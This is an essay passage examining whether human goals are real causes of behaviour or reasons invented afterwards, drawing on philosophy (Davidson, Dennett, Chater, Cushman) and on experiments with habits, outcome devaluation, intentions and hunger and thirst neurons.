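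## If a reason is made up afterwards, was there no goal?

Someone reading at home gets up, walks to the kitchen and opens the fridge. When a flatmate asks why, they say, "I was hungry." A sceptic about goals could argue from scenes like this one as follows:

1. People often construct the explanation of an act after the act.
2. An explanation constructed in this way does not report what caused the act.
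3. If a person cannot report a goal that caused the act, no goal caused it.
4. So goals are stories.

The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs give some support to the first step, although people did much better at explaining their choices of homes and films. Since the first step is only that people often make up reasons, the argument could at most show that some goals are made up afterwards. Its bigger problems are the assumptions that an explanation given after acting must be false and that a goal nobody can report doesn't exist.

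### A late explanation can be correct

Mechanics explain breakdowns after they happen, and they are often right. So the sceptic needs some reason beyond the timing to think that people are wrong when they explain their own actions afterwards.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts much of what the sceptic believes. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people find out what they believe and want by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret other people. Some of the evidence comes from people who write essays against their own opinions. They tend to move towards the view they argued for if they wrote because of a request that was hard to refuse, but not if they wrote for money. The unpaid writers seem to infer their opinion from having written the essay, while the paid writers can explain the essay by the money.

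But Carruthers thinks that beliefs and goals are real states that cause behaviour, even though people have no direct view of them. When the person at the fridge says "I was hungry", they are inferring it from evidence such as a growling stomach, the memory of a small lunch and a mental picture of last night's curry. They do this so quickly that it feels like looking inward. If they did go to the kitchen because they were hungry, the inference is correct.

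The sceptic could reply that a correct inference still isn't a report, just as someone who correctly guesses that it is raining in Lima isn't reporting the weather there. That seems fair, but it concerns how people know their goals and gives no reason to doubt that they have any.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Even if the person was hungry, that may not be why they went to the kitchen. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The person may have wanted food and believed there was some in the fridge, but got up only because they always wander into the kitchen at the end of a chapter. Hunger was the reason they acted only if it caused them to act.

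This distinction partly supports the sceptic, because it means that a reason can fit an act perfectly without explaining it. But when one reason is ruled out, another of the person's wants may still explain the act. Someone who says "I was hungry" may have gone to the fridge because they were thirsty or wanted a break from a dull book. The reason they gave would then be false, but the trip would still have had a goal.

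Davidson later pointed out that a want and a belief can cause what someone does without being their reason for doing it. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. Likewise, hunger might make someone so light-headed that they stumble into the fridge and knock it open. Davidson concluded that the want has to cause the act in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Most philosophers who think that reasons are causes still regard this as an unsolved problem.

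### Goals that nobody can report

A baby who pulls a blanket to bring a toy within reach can't report a goal, and neither can a dog that scratches at the door. If an act has a goal only when the one acting can report it, then neither the baby nor the dog is trying to do anything. The sceptic could accept this, but then seems to be using "goal" to mean "goal that one can report", so the conclusion follows from the definition alone.

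Adults also have aims they don't report. Someone may keep finding errands that take them past a colleague's desk, and change their route when the colleague moves, well before they notice they are doing it. Their friends may notice first. When the person admits it, they seem to be discovering something about the past few weeks, not making it up.

Most of the experiments on false explanations don't support the sceptic's view either, since the shoppers who didn't realise that the stockings' position had influenced their choice still knew what they were after. The split-brain patient who got up when only his right hemisphere had seen the word "walk" is better evidence for the sceptic, because he gave a false goal, getting a drink. But he arguably had another goal, to follow the instruction, which his speaking hemisphere didn't know about.

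### Chater's claim that there is nothing to know

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater has a more radical view, which doesn't depend on confusing goals with reports of them. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden, stored motives to be right or wrong about, and that their minds improvise each thought when it is needed, including thoughts about what they want.

Chater begins with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. There is no fact about whether she really wanted to die beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater argues that a real Anna who had survived couldn't settle the question either, because anything she told her doctors about her motives would be one more interpretation. On this view, the person at the fridge may have had no particular motive before the flatmate asked. They come up with an answer in response to the question, and it feels as though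 it had been there all along.

Part of Chater's evidence comes from vision. Our eyes pick up detail only in a small area, although we feel that we see a whole page of print clearly. When a computer tracks a reader's gaze and replaces all the letters outside that area with x's, the reader often doesn't notice. Readers find normal text wherever they look, so they assume it was there before they looked. Chater thinks that people make the same mistake about their motives. An answer comes to mind whenever they ask themselves what they want, so they assume it was there before they asked. He also relies on the split-brain patients and on choice blindness.

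His other main evidence is that people's preferences are unstable. In an experiment by Ivo Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2009), people bid money to avoid painful electric shocks. Their bids depended heavily on how painful the other recent shocks had been and on how much cash they had just received. Eldar Shafir (1993) found something similar when he asked people to decide an imaginary custody case between an average parent and one with striking strengths and striking faults. Asked which parent should get the child, 64% chose the striking parent. In a separate group asked which parent should be denied the child, 55% also chose the striking parent. If everyone had a settled preference, the two figures would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%.

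These results are good evidence that people construct some preferences on the spot, but weaker evidence that they construct all of them. Shafir's figures could arise if only 19% of people favoured the striking parent for both roles, so up to 81% could have had a settled view. The participants had also never thought about these parents before, whereas most people who open a fridge have plenty of experience with food.

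Some results also suggest that people have real feelings that their stated reasons can get wrong. In a study of couples by Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1984), people predicted how their relationship would go. Those who first listed reasons for its state made worse predictions than those who just answered. That would be odd if both groups had made up their answers on the spot. A more natural explanation is that people had a fairly stable feeling about their partner, and that looking for reasons they could put into words distracted them from it.

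Chater explains people's consistency by saying that each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones, so people build up precedents and stay in character. But a memory trace that makes someone look for food night after night, and look elsewhere when the fridge is empty, does most of what a stored motive is supposed to do, so the disagreement is partly about what to call it. Hunger is also a hard case for Chater if bodily states can count as motives, because the body can be short of food whether or not anyone asks about it.

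### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that goals could be real without being items stored in the head. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we assume that it has beliefs and desires, work out what it would be sensible for it to do, and predict that it will do that. Dennett thought that if the predictions keep succeeding, it really has those beliefs and desires.

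A physicist who knew the position of every particle in a flat could calculate that a person's arm is about to open the fridge. If the fridge were broken, the physicist would have to redo the calculation to find that the person's hand will pick up a phone to order a pizza. Someone who assumes that the person wants food can predict both acts, and wouldn't be surprised if the person ate a banana instead. A physicist who never used the idea of wanting food would miss what these acts have in common.

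In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett connected this to the length of descriptions. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. "Repeat 01 five hundred times" completely describes the thousand-digit sequence 010101…, while most random sequences of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. A few errors don't destroy a pattern, because "repeat 01 five hundred times, except at the 40th digit" is still short. Similarly, "wants food about five hours after the last meal" might summarise a month of someone's trips to kitchens, cafés and corner shops, with a few exceptions. The utility function for the twitching robot fails this test because it has to list every twitch.

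Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which suggests that he didn't regard goals as convenient fictions. A ladder's centre of gravity isn't a particle inside it, but the ladder falls over if that point moves too far to one side. Fiction doesn't constrain anyone in this way. If Conan Doyle never gave Sherlock Holmes a blood type, nobody can be mistaken about what it is. But the person at the fridge could be wrong about having been hungry, and if they ignore the curry and walk off with a beer, the flatmate will have good reason to think they weren't hungry.

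Dennett's view doesn't explain Davidson's "because", though. Something in the body or brain has to get a person out of the chair, and a pattern in a month of snacks can't do that. Dennett was willing to leave the details of the machinery open. This seems acceptable if the question is whether people have goals, but it leaves unanswered whether hunger or habit caused this particular trip to the kitchen.

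### Made-up reasons that become goals

In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) argues that a made-up reason can be useful even when it is wrong, because people often go on to adopt it. He notes that instincts, habits and social norms influence behaviour without any planning, yet tend to push people towards things that are good for them. For example, someone who jumps back from a snake by instinct may have no opinion about snakes. If they then explain the jump by deciding that snakes are dangerous, they are wrong about why they jumped, but they now have a true belief to use in making plans.

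The same can happen with goals. Suppose the person at the fridge worked late shifts for a year, needed food at ten every night, and still goes there at that time without thinking. If they explain tonight's trip by saying that they like to eat something before bed, they may start to want this. The habit depends on the kitchen and wouldn't help them in a hotel, but someone with the goal can go out and find a shop. Cushman calls such explanations useful fictions.

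Cushman describes the reasoning as a kind of backwards planning. A planner goes from desires and beliefs to an action, and someone explaining an action goes the other way, using Bayes' rule:

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

Here d stands for desires, b for beliefs and a for the action. Under this rule, a set of desires and beliefs is a good explanation if it would have made the action likely and was fairly likely to begin with.

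Suppose that on a typical evening the person has a 20% chance of being hungry, a 10% chance of being thirsty and a 70% chance of being neither. The chance that they open the fridge in the next few minutes is 60% if they are hungry, 50% if they are thirsty and, out of habit, 10% if they are neither. Multiplying each pair gives 12%, 5% and 7%, which add up to 24%. So if they open the fridge, the chance that they were hungry is 12/24, or 50%, and the chance that it was only habit is 7/24, or 29%. But Cushman thinks people tend to treat all behaviour as if it came from reasoning. If they leave out habit, their estimate of the chance that they were hungry rises to 12/17, or 71%, and they would say "I was hungry" with more confidence than they should.

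Making up reasons afterwards would do harm if all unplanned acts were mistakes. Cushman gives the example of someone who wants cookies, knows they are in the kitchen and goes to the living room by mistake. If this person then decides they never wanted cookies, the mistake has changed their mind for the worse. So the theory depends on habits and instincts being right fairly often.

### Does it happen, and does it help?

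Several of the 26 commentaries published with Cushman's article question whether people do this much. In one of his main examples, people liked a holiday destination more after they thought they had chosen it subliminally, though the experimenters had assigned it at random. The psychologist Tom Stafford points out that the average rating rose by only about 0.07 on a six-point scale. The shifts in two classic experiments were larger, but still only 11% to 13% of the scale. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann add that, in studies that follow people over time, attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes. This suggests that what people say they want usually comes before what they do, which is a problem for the sceptic as well as for Cushman.

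Cushman replies that people should learn little from a random choice, and that someone who feels drawn to Greece in a travel agency can learn more from that feeling. That is reasonable, but it means the best-controlled experiments can't give his theory much support. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle suggest a more direct test. If making up reasons improves planning, people should plan worse when something stops them from making up reasons. The article offers little evidence either way.

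Other commentators think Cushman picked an unusually innocent kind of rationalisation. The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe a customer, Dana, who gets $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that the cashier is careless and once sold her a damp newspaper, so she may as well keep the money. She makes up her reason before she acts, and it makes her thinking worse. Cushman accepts that much rationalisation is self-serving like this, but says he was describing another kind.

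Self-serving reasons don't support the view that goals are stories made up afterwards. Dana's reasons are false because they hide that she wants the money. Similarly, if someone on a diet opens the fridge because they crave cheesecake and says they were faint with hunger, their false story hides the goal they had, which was to eat the cheesecake.

Made-up reasons may also be mainly for other people. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in another reply to Cushman that people give reasons to protect their reputations, then stick to those reasons because others hold them to what they said. If the person at the fridge has told the flatmate that they were hungry, they will look odd if they close the door and go back to their book, so they eat something. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka similarly suggest that the main benefit is being predictable, which makes someone a better partner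 to work with. In both proposals, the reason affects what the person does next even if it is false.

Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object that a habit may already have a real reason, so the person doesn't need to make one up. If the person formed the fridge habit to eat, a standing desire for food explains tonight's trip, and "I wanted something to eat" is true. If they had forgotten that they had just had dinner, they would say so rather than invent a reason. Cushman answers that some habits store only how rewarding an action has been in the past, without any belief about what it leads to. Both kinds of habit probably exist. Researchers can tell them apart by making the food unwanted and seeing whether the person still goes to get it.

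A commentary by Walter Veit, Dennett and five others makes a similar point about instincts as well as habits. They think something like a goal is already implicit in the behaviour, and that rationalising puts it into words. Cushman wants to distinguish more sharply between reasoning and merely behaving sensibly. A thermostat behaves sensibly, but a person who turns it up has often thought about what will happen.

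The philosopher Adina Roskies raises a more important problem for the sceptic. If people adopt the goals they make up and then act on them, later explanations that mention those goals will be true. So on Cushman's own account, false explanations should become less common over time. For example, someone who wrongly said they like a snack before bed, and then came to want one, will be right when they say it next month.

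### Choosing again after a swap

Choice blindness offers some evidence that people adopt the preferences they defend. When someone explains why they chose a face they actually rejected, their preference may have changed, although they are usually described as mistaken about their choice. The philosopher Dominic Lopes thinks that people in the experiment with faces believe they chose the face in front of them, and that this belief makes them prefer it. They would then be right about what they prefer now, and wrong only in thinking they had preferred it all along.

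Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested how long such changes last. They asked people to rate political statements, then showed them some of their answers reversed. People accepted about half of the reversed answers. When the researchers asked again, those people's views had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger among people who had explained the false answer than among those who had only acknowledged it.

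This fits a change of preference better than a momentary mistake. It is also hard to explain as people noticing the switch and playing along, though a wish to seem consistent might account for some of it. However, Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who have run many of these experiments, mention in their commentary on Cushman that some people argue for the swapped option and later return to their original choice. People's answers also stayed much the same throughout on the political statements that the researchers did not alter, which is hard to reconcile with Chater's view unless precedents can keep an attitude almost as stable as a stored one would be.

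If the flatmate asks, "After the cheesecake again?", the person who came for curry may say yes, explain what is so good about the cheesecake, and actually want some by the time they pick up a fork.

### Animals that make up no reasons

Yong, Li and Kanazawa, in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, go further than Cushman and propose that making up reasons is what sets humans apart from other animals. They argue that people care more about having a coherent account of themselves than an accurate one, because a coherent account helps them act decisively and feel in control. They distinguish two motives: sometimes people don't know the truth and are trying to work it out, and sometimes they may know it but prefer something else. Someone might say "I was hungry" because they had no idea why they got up, or because they would rather not admit that they were bored.

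The claim about other animals is weak, and Yong and colleagues call it speculative. They rely partly on brain imaging, which suggests that certain regions work together in people in a way they don't in other animals. But nobody can ask an animal for its reasons. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point out in their commentary on Cushman that capuchin monkeys come to like a treat less after rejecting it, much as people do. That may be a simple, wordless form of the same process.

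A thirsty dog walks to its water bowl, and if the bowl is empty it may try the garden pond. If Yong and colleagues are right, the dog does this without telling itself a story about it. That is a problem for the sceptic, who would have to say either that the dog has no goal or that the goal exists only in the minds of the people watching. But those people can test whether the dog has a goal by moving the water and seeing whether the dog follows.

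## Do people act differently when their goals change?

Psychologists can give someone a goal, or make a goal worthless, and then watch what the person does. If people only made up their goals after acting, neither change should affect their behaviour.

### Strengthening an intention

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, so variation in what people intend accounts for about 28% of the variation in what they do. But a correlation can't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who has jogged every morning for years will say they intend to jog tomorrow, and they probably will, but the intention may be just a forecast based on habit.

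To rule this out, researchers have to change some people's intentions and leave other people's alone. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) is a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that did so, which means it combines their results into one estimate. Each experiment randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something or to a comparison group, then compared what the two groups did afterward.

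They measured each effect as

d = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores are spread. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.

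Reasons made up afterwards can't explain this result, because the treatments were randomly assigned and came before the behaviour. But the change in intentions may not have caused all of the change in behaviour. A leaflet that persuades someone to floss may also show them how to do it, and the instructions could account for some of the change. McDermott also contrasts the result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau (2012), which found a weaker effect. Sheeran and Webb (2016) themselves stress in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* how often people fail to act on good intentions.

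People sometimes fail to act on a goal because they let the right moment pass. They can prepare for that moment with an "implementation intention", an if-then plan that links a situation to an action. A person who intends to exercise more might decide, "If I get home from work on a Tuesday, then I will put on my running shoes." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans and found that they helped people achieve their goals (d = 0.65).

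An update by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), *The when and how of planning*, covers 642 tests. Effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Plans worked better when people rehearsed them and put them in if-then form.

An if-then plan ties an action to a cue, so it is a bit like a habit that someone forms on purpose. But the plans also had larger effects when people were highly motivated to pursue the goal, which would be odd if, as a sceptic might say, only the cue mattered once the plan was in place. And people made the plan before they acted, because of something they wanted to achieve.

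### Sticking with a goal after choosing it

Researchers can also test whether a goal makes a difference by offering people the same options before and after they pick one. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) review such experiments in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*. They define goals as mental representations of desired future outcomes that guide sustained behaviour, a stricter definition than the sceptic's opponents need.

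In one of these experiments, adults and children chose between two goals that they would later have to pursue. The researchers revealed what each goal would require either before or after the choice. When people learned this only after choosing, they strongly tended to stay with the goal they had picked. The choice alone was enough to produce this tendency, since they had not yet put any work or money into either goal. This differs from sitting through a bad film to avoid wasting the money spent on the ticket.

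In another experiment, people worked towards a goal in small steps while they kept receiving news about the value of that goal and the alternatives. Sometimes they would have done better to switch. People increasingly ignored the news about the alternatives, but still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed people were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

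If a goal were only a label that people attach to their behaviour later, it would be hard to see why they would act differently when their goals change. Chater, who thinks that people improvise their motives, could reply that they are just following the precedent of their first choice. Some people may also stick with a choice to look consistent. On either account, though, something that a person settled earlier affects what they do and notice later, even before anybody asks them to explain themselves.

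Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness is often sensible. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne doesn't have to reconsider dinner every time they pass a restaurant, and their housemate can safely buy the pasta. If the usual shop has run out of lasagne sheets, the cook may drive to another shop before considering a different recipe. This is goal-directed behaviour in the broad sense, since only the means change.

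A goal can also outlast the reason for adopting it. Holton and colleagues cite the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people take up a sport for reasons such as exercise or company, but mainly want to win once they are playing. A footballer who says they sprinted to stay healthy may be giving their reason for joining the game instead of their reason for sprinting. Not all goals serve the body, either. Saint Simeon Stylites stayed on top of a desert pillar for 36 years to seek spiritual purity.

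### Libet's experiments on the timing of decisions

Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s seem to show that intentions form too late to cause actions. Libet asked people to make a small movement, such as flexing a finger, whenever they felt like it, and to note on a clock when they became aware of deciding to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the "readiness potential", a slow build-up of brain activity before the movement. People reported deciding several hundred milliseconds after the build-up began. Many researchers concluded that the brain decides unconsciously and that the person only becomes aware of the decision afterwards.

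In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential* (2018), the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger instead explains the build-up as random fluctuations in brain activity that add up until they happen to cross a threshold, at which point the person moves. To see the readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity leading up to it. Because every recording ends with the activity reaching the threshold, the average climbs towards it, even if the movement was not yet settled when the climb began. Similarly, if we picked out gamblers who had just reached £100 and averaged their winnings over the previous hour, the average would rise fairly smoothly, although an hour earlier it was still down to luck whether any of them would reach £100.

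On this account, according to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of the decision. *Probing for intentions* (2025) acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects.

Even if Libet was right, his experiment would give little support to the view that people are not goal-directed. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that all the participants had agreed to flex a finger before the recording started. That intention came well before the build-up of brain activity and explains why they moved a finger at all. At most, they became aware only late of exactly when they would move, and they had no reason to prefer one moment to another.

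### Making a reward worthless

Outcome devaluation works in the opposite direction, by spoiling something that an animal or a person has been working for. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then made some of the rats averse to the lever's food and others averse to the free food, by following that food with an injection that made them ill. When the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those averse to the lever's food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

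All the rats had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. Nor could the rats have learned during the final test that the lever now produced something disgusting, because it produced nothing. They had to combine two facts that they had learned separately, that pressing the lever brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. A rat that had only learned to press whenever it saw the lever would have carried on as before. (Value can rise as well as fall, as when a shortage of salt makes rats seek out a salty taste that used to repel them.)

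This is the narrow sense of goal-directed action in its simplest form, and it doesn't require a story. But Dickinson and colleagues later found that rats with a great deal of practice kept pressing the lever even when they no longer wanted the food. Pressing had become a habit triggered by the lever itself. So two rats can press a lever the same way, one for the food and the other out of habit, and nobody can tell which is which until the food loses its value.

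### Five failures to create a habit

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that practice turns people's actions into habits too. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. People with one day of practice then pressed less for that snack, but people with three days of practice did not.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce an effect like this, using four different tasks. The last two experiments copied Tricomi's closely.

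| What people worked for | What took away its value | Shorter practice | Longer practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to either wrist | Disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | Removing one earpiece | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins that could win cinema vouchers | Announcing that some coins now cost points | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
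| M&M's and corn chips | Eating one until they wanted no more | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| M&M's and popcorn | Eating as much of one as they wanted | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

As in the experiment with rats, people received no rewards or punishments during the final test, so they couldn't learn anything new from it. On average, they still cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected shock by 74%, but their responses to the signal for the live one by only 2%. With the noises, they cut their responses by 79% for the ear without an earpiece and barely changed them for the other ear.

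Extra practice didn't reliably make people less flexible in any of the experiments. The result with noises was ambiguous, because people who had 48 trials per signal seemed to differ from those who had four, but people who had 96 did not. The evidence was clearer in the experiments with coins and snacks, where the results were about four times as likely if extra practice had no effect on flexibility as if it had one.

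The popcorn experiment ended with a faster test, in which each signal stayed on the screen for only 0.8 seconds. Out of 27 chances for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for the one they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other. Those who had practised for three days were more likely to say that they had pressed without having to remember to. Pressing may have felt more automatic to them, but they were just as quick to stop pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

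These results are a problem for the sceptic, because after thousands of identical presses people still acted according to what they wanted at the time. They don't rule out habit, which could explain why people in both snack experiments kept pressing quite a lot for food they had had enough of. But de Wit and colleagues couldn't make this pressing increase with practice, as a habit should.

### Why the habits didn't appear

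The participants may not have practised for long enough. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* adds that habits depend heavily on surroundings, and that laboratories cram the practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar room.

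*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) gives some reasons to doubt this explanation. The study tested for habits after three days of practice by weakening the link between pressing and getting the reward, instead of spoiling the reward, and found none. The paper suggests that more practice probably wouldn't have helped much, because people's rate of pressing had levelled off early and, in previous research, habits were not much more apparent after several weeks than after a few days.

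Pool and colleagues concluded instead that people form habits too quickly for extra practice to matter. When they repeated Tricomi's experiment at several sites, most people failed to cut back on the snack they had just eaten, even after a single day of practice. Gera and colleagues found much the same when they ran the experiment in a brain scanner.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that many of those people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it right away, so they might have been saving some for later, or they might have been pressing out of boredom. To remove these motives, the researchers had 107 students press keys for pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which were worth money. Then they told the students that one of the two would now cost them money.

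This time, about two thirds of the students clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the others changed it to some extent. The share who clearly changed was 77% after three days of practice and 56% after one, the reverse of what we would expect if practice builds habits. Students who found the loss-making item less unpleasant tended to adjust less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments and found weaker correlations of the same kind, 0.20 and 0.28.

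This is decent evidence that some apparent habits are really goals that the experimenters failed to remove. But the correlations are modest, so much of the behavior could still be habitual. An explicit warning about losing money also prompts people to stop and think, which may be what allows them to override a habit. De Wit and colleagues had the same worry about their experiment with coins.

That points to a fourth explanation, that people in laboratories form habits but are too attentive to act on them. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, Oh and Collins (2025) tried to measure what people did before they could correct themselves. Participants steered an orange figure through a small maze and learned which key to press at each of its four arms, over either 200 or 600 trials. Then a blue figure appeared, for which the keys for two of the arms were swapped. In the final test,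 the two figures appeared in random order, and people had three seconds at each arm to press as many keys as they liked.

People who had practised longer were more likely to slip back into using the orange figure's keys when steering the blue one. But the difference showed mainly in presses made between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after they reached the arm, and had mostly disappeared after two seconds. People seem to have acted out of habit at first, then noticed and pressed the key they needed.

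If this is right, the time limits in earlier experiments may have been too long. In a study by Hardwick and colleagues, people who had practised a task fell back on old responses when they had to answer within 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, but not when they had longer. The 0.8 seconds allowed in the popcorn experiment might have been just enough for people to check whether they wanted popcorn. Collins changed which key was correct, not what a correct press was worth, so that experiment isn't a direct test of devaluation. Still, this explanation seems the most promising, because it accounts for both the habits people plainly have and the difficulty of finding them in people who are concentrating.

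### Habits that serve a goal

Outside the laboratory, people spend much of the day doing things they have done hundreds of times before. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in Britain and Australia what they were doing six times a day for a week. They distinguished between habits that trigger an action and habits that help people carry it out. For example, someone may decide each evening whether to cook, but chop the onions without thinking.

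People reported that habit triggered 65% of what they were doing and helped them carry out 88% of it, but that 76% was also in line with what they intended. Since 65% and 76% add up to 141%, at least 41% of the behaviour must have been both triggered by habit and in line with what the person intended.

A habit can serve a goal even when the goal no longer guides each act. Suppose someone wants to control their blood pressure and decides to take a pill whenever they make their morning coffee. After a few months, they reach for the pills as soon as the kettle boils, without thinking about their blood pressure. If their doctor stops the treatment on Monday, they may well still reach for the pills on Tuesday.

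The person also still has the goal. When the packet runs out, they go to the chemist for more. *An app with brief behavioural support to promote physical activity*, a plan for a trial with people who have had cancer, points out that habits can help people even on days when they care less about a goal than usual. The trial encourages them to make a habit of starting to exercise, since this kind of habit seems to keep people exercising.

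A habit can also continue when it serves no purpose. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment that gave people stale popcorn. Those who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more of it in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. This is close to an outcome devaluation test of a habit people already had, and here the habit did show in their behaviour.

We should be careful with the percentages, because all of them come from people's descriptions of themselves. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* points out that people answering habit questionnaires have to report on processes they may not be conscious of. The most widely used questionnaires also leave out the cue, although responding to a cue is central to habit. The laboratory popcorn experiment suggests that people can feel that they are acting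 more automatically without becoming any less flexible.

The 76% figure for intentions is much weaker evidence for goals than the experiments in which researchers changed what people wanted and saw their behaviour change. People gave their ratings when they were already doing something, and someone halfway through a biscuit, for example, may decide only then that they had meant to eat it.

### Urges and tendencies

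A more moderate sceptic could accept all these experiments and still think that goals are a poor guide to what people do. Most people do much the same things every day, and those things often have little to do with their stated goals. On this view, anyone who wants to predict what people will do should learn their tendencies and ignore their goals.

People often fail to act on their goals. *Urges vs. Goals* describes Joe, a student who is proud of his drive to make something of himself. When he sits down to study, he looks out of the window and doodles, and when someone sends him a link about which degrees lead to the highest earnings, he never gets round to reading it. He nearly always follows his urges, the emotional pulls of the moment, instead of his goal. In a meta-analysis by Webb and Sheeran, people's behaviour changed only about half as much as their intentions did.

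In compulsive behaviour, urges can be stronger still. Some psychologists think that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat actions such as hand-washing to relieve anxiety, which would be a goal. Others think these actions are habits that have got out of control. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (2026) followed people in daily life and found that their compulsions were much more closely related to urges than to anxiety or obsessive thoughts. This fits the habit explanation fairly well, although an urge could also come from a goal. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people with the disorder may have ordinary habits but more difficulty overriding them.

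Joe's ambition could still be real. *Urges vs. Goals* observes that people are as bad at researching hospitals for themselves as they are for their parents, and nobody concludes from this that they don't mind dying. They would run from a tiger, because seeing one readily produces an urge to act, while a table of hospital statistics doesn't. People also do many things they have hardly any urge to do. For example, most drivers get their cars serviced, though few ever feel an urge to have the oil changed.

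One reader objected that the essay exaggerates the gap between people's goals and their actions. If goals had so little influence, the reader argued, nearly everyone would live as chaotically as the few people who try to get by on urges alone. The reader thought it more likely that people have limited willpower and use it for the goals that matter most to them. Another explanation in the discussion is that other people provide the urges that goals don't. Someone who doesn't feel like cleaning the flat may feel like it an hour before guests arrive.

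Tendencies and goals are good for predicting different things. Suppose a parent drives to their child's school at 8.40 every weekday. This tendency is enough to predict what they will do on an ordinary Thursday, and it also explains why they sometimes turn towards the school on a Saturday when they meant to go to the supermarket. But if a burst pipe closes the school and the pupils are sent to a church hall across town, the tendency predicts that the parent will drive to the school as usual. Anyone who knows that the parent is trying to get their child to class will expect them to drive to the church hall, even though they have never driven there before.

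## How do hunger and thirst steer behaviour?

The respondent on LessWrong said that eating and sleeping, rather than driving children to school, plainly show that people have goals. Eating and drinking also suit experiments well, because physiologists can measure what a body is short of, find the brain cells that react to the shortage, and switch those cells on or off to see whether the animal's behaviour changes.

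### From a water shortage to a drink

When a body loses water, the blood becomes more concentrated, and its volume and pressure can fall. Cells in two small areas of the brain react to these changes because those areas lack the usual barrier between blood and brain. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes how these cells detect extra sodium and signal parts of the outer brain, where thirst arises.

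Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded the activity of thirst neurons in mice. They made the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre while the mice were awake. The neurons became more active after an injection of concentrated salt, after substances that lowered blood volume or blood pressure, and after a night without water.

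These "thirst neurons" also make mice drink. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers used light to stimulate the neurons in mice that had already drunk all they wanted. These mice licked a water spout about 508 times, compared with three times for other mice. Zimmerman and colleagues silenced the neurons in thirsty mice. The mice stopped drinking, and started again about two minutes after the silencing ended. Silencing the neurons didn't stop hungry mice from eating, so it hadn't simply made the mice sluggish.

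### What hunger changes

Hunger works in a similar way but involves more signals. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin. *Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger* describes AgRP neurons, a group of neurons at the base of the brain that react to rising ghrelin and falling blood sugar. Fat cells release leptin, a hormone that signals how much energy the body has stored and suppresses eating.

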